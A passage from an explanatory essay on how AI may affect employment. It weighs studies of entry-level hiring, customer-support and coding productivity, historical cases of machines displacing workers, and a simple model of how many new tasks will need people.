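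Other research is divided. Stanford's Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) notes that several studies have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain. Humlum and Vestergaard linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and found almost no effect of AI chatbots on earnings or hours. But their data end in 2024, when AI was much weaker, and Danish employers may respond differently. Together, these studies make it likely that something has reduced entry-level hiring in occupations exposed to AI, but they don't yet show how much of the reduction AI caused.

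### More code and slightly more software

The framework also predicts that cheaper output can create work, but only if workers produce more of what people want to buy. Some experiments have found large productivity gains. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed about 5,000 customer support agents at a company that introduced an AI assistant in stages. With the assistant, agents solved about 15% more problems per hour on average. Beginners gained most, and the most skilled agents gained little.

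Firms are hiring fewer beginners even though AI helps beginners most. A firm that needs to answer a fixed number of calls can use the improvement to manage with fewer of them. In the formula for employment, ε would then be close to zero. The customer support study covers one company and an early assistant that advised workers, whereas newer systems can handle many conversations without a person.

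A gain in one task can fade before it reaches customers, as it has in software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. With a 180% increase, each release takes more than twice as much coding activity as before. Programmers may be writing code that nobody needed, or testing, design and other human work may be holding up releases, making them what Jones and Tonetti call weak links (see "Which work might remain with people").

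Downloads matter for employment because programmers gain from cheaper code only if customers want more software. However, customers may take time to find new programs, and download figures miss the large share of code that companies write for their own use. The result is therefore better evidence that coding activity is a poor measure of AI's economic effect than that the effect will stay small.

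### New tasks that machines can also do

Machines have often displaced nearly everyone in an occupation, but they have never displaced most people from the economy. Part of the reason is that each change was either narrow or slow. Telephone operators were 2% of working women. Farm workers were 40% of the workforce, but their share fell by an average of less than 0.4 percentage points a year over the twentieth century. If AI took over half of today's work in twenty years, it would displace people more than six times as fast, and these episodes don't show that an economy could create new jobs at that rate.

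Feigenbaum and Gross are more optimistic about the speed of automation. They point out that dial telephones eliminated operators' jobs more abruptly than most occupations are likely to disappear today, and that young women still found other work. The comparison is fair for a single occupation, but it is less reassuring if AI affects typists, waitresses and operators at once, because the young women who came after the operators relied on other employers needing more workers.

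An even greater difference is that the old machines couldn't do the new work. A telephone switch couldn't type a letter, so an employer who wanted more letters had to hire a typist. AGI could do a new task as soon as somebody thought of it. New tasks would still raise output, but they would create a need for people only where buyers wanted a human or machines were too expensive (What human labour would earn if machines could do all of it).

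Today's AI is somewhere between the telephone switch and AGI. Suppose machines take over 1% of human tasks every year and firms invent enough new tasks to replace them. If people do all of the new tasks, the amount of human work stays the same. If machines do half of them from the start, human work falls by 22% over fifty years. If machines do all of them, it falls by 39%. The past therefore gives little guidance unless we know what share of new tasks will need people. That share was close to 100% in every earlier case.

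New jobs also have to last long enough to be worth learning. Young women who took up typing in the 1920s could use the skill for the rest of their working lives, since computers did not remove most typing jobs until the 1980s and 1990s. A student who spends four years preparing for a new occupation today may find that AI can do the work before they graduate. Young people have adapted better than older workers because they had not yet committed to an occupation, but that advantage disappears if every occupation they might choose is about to change.
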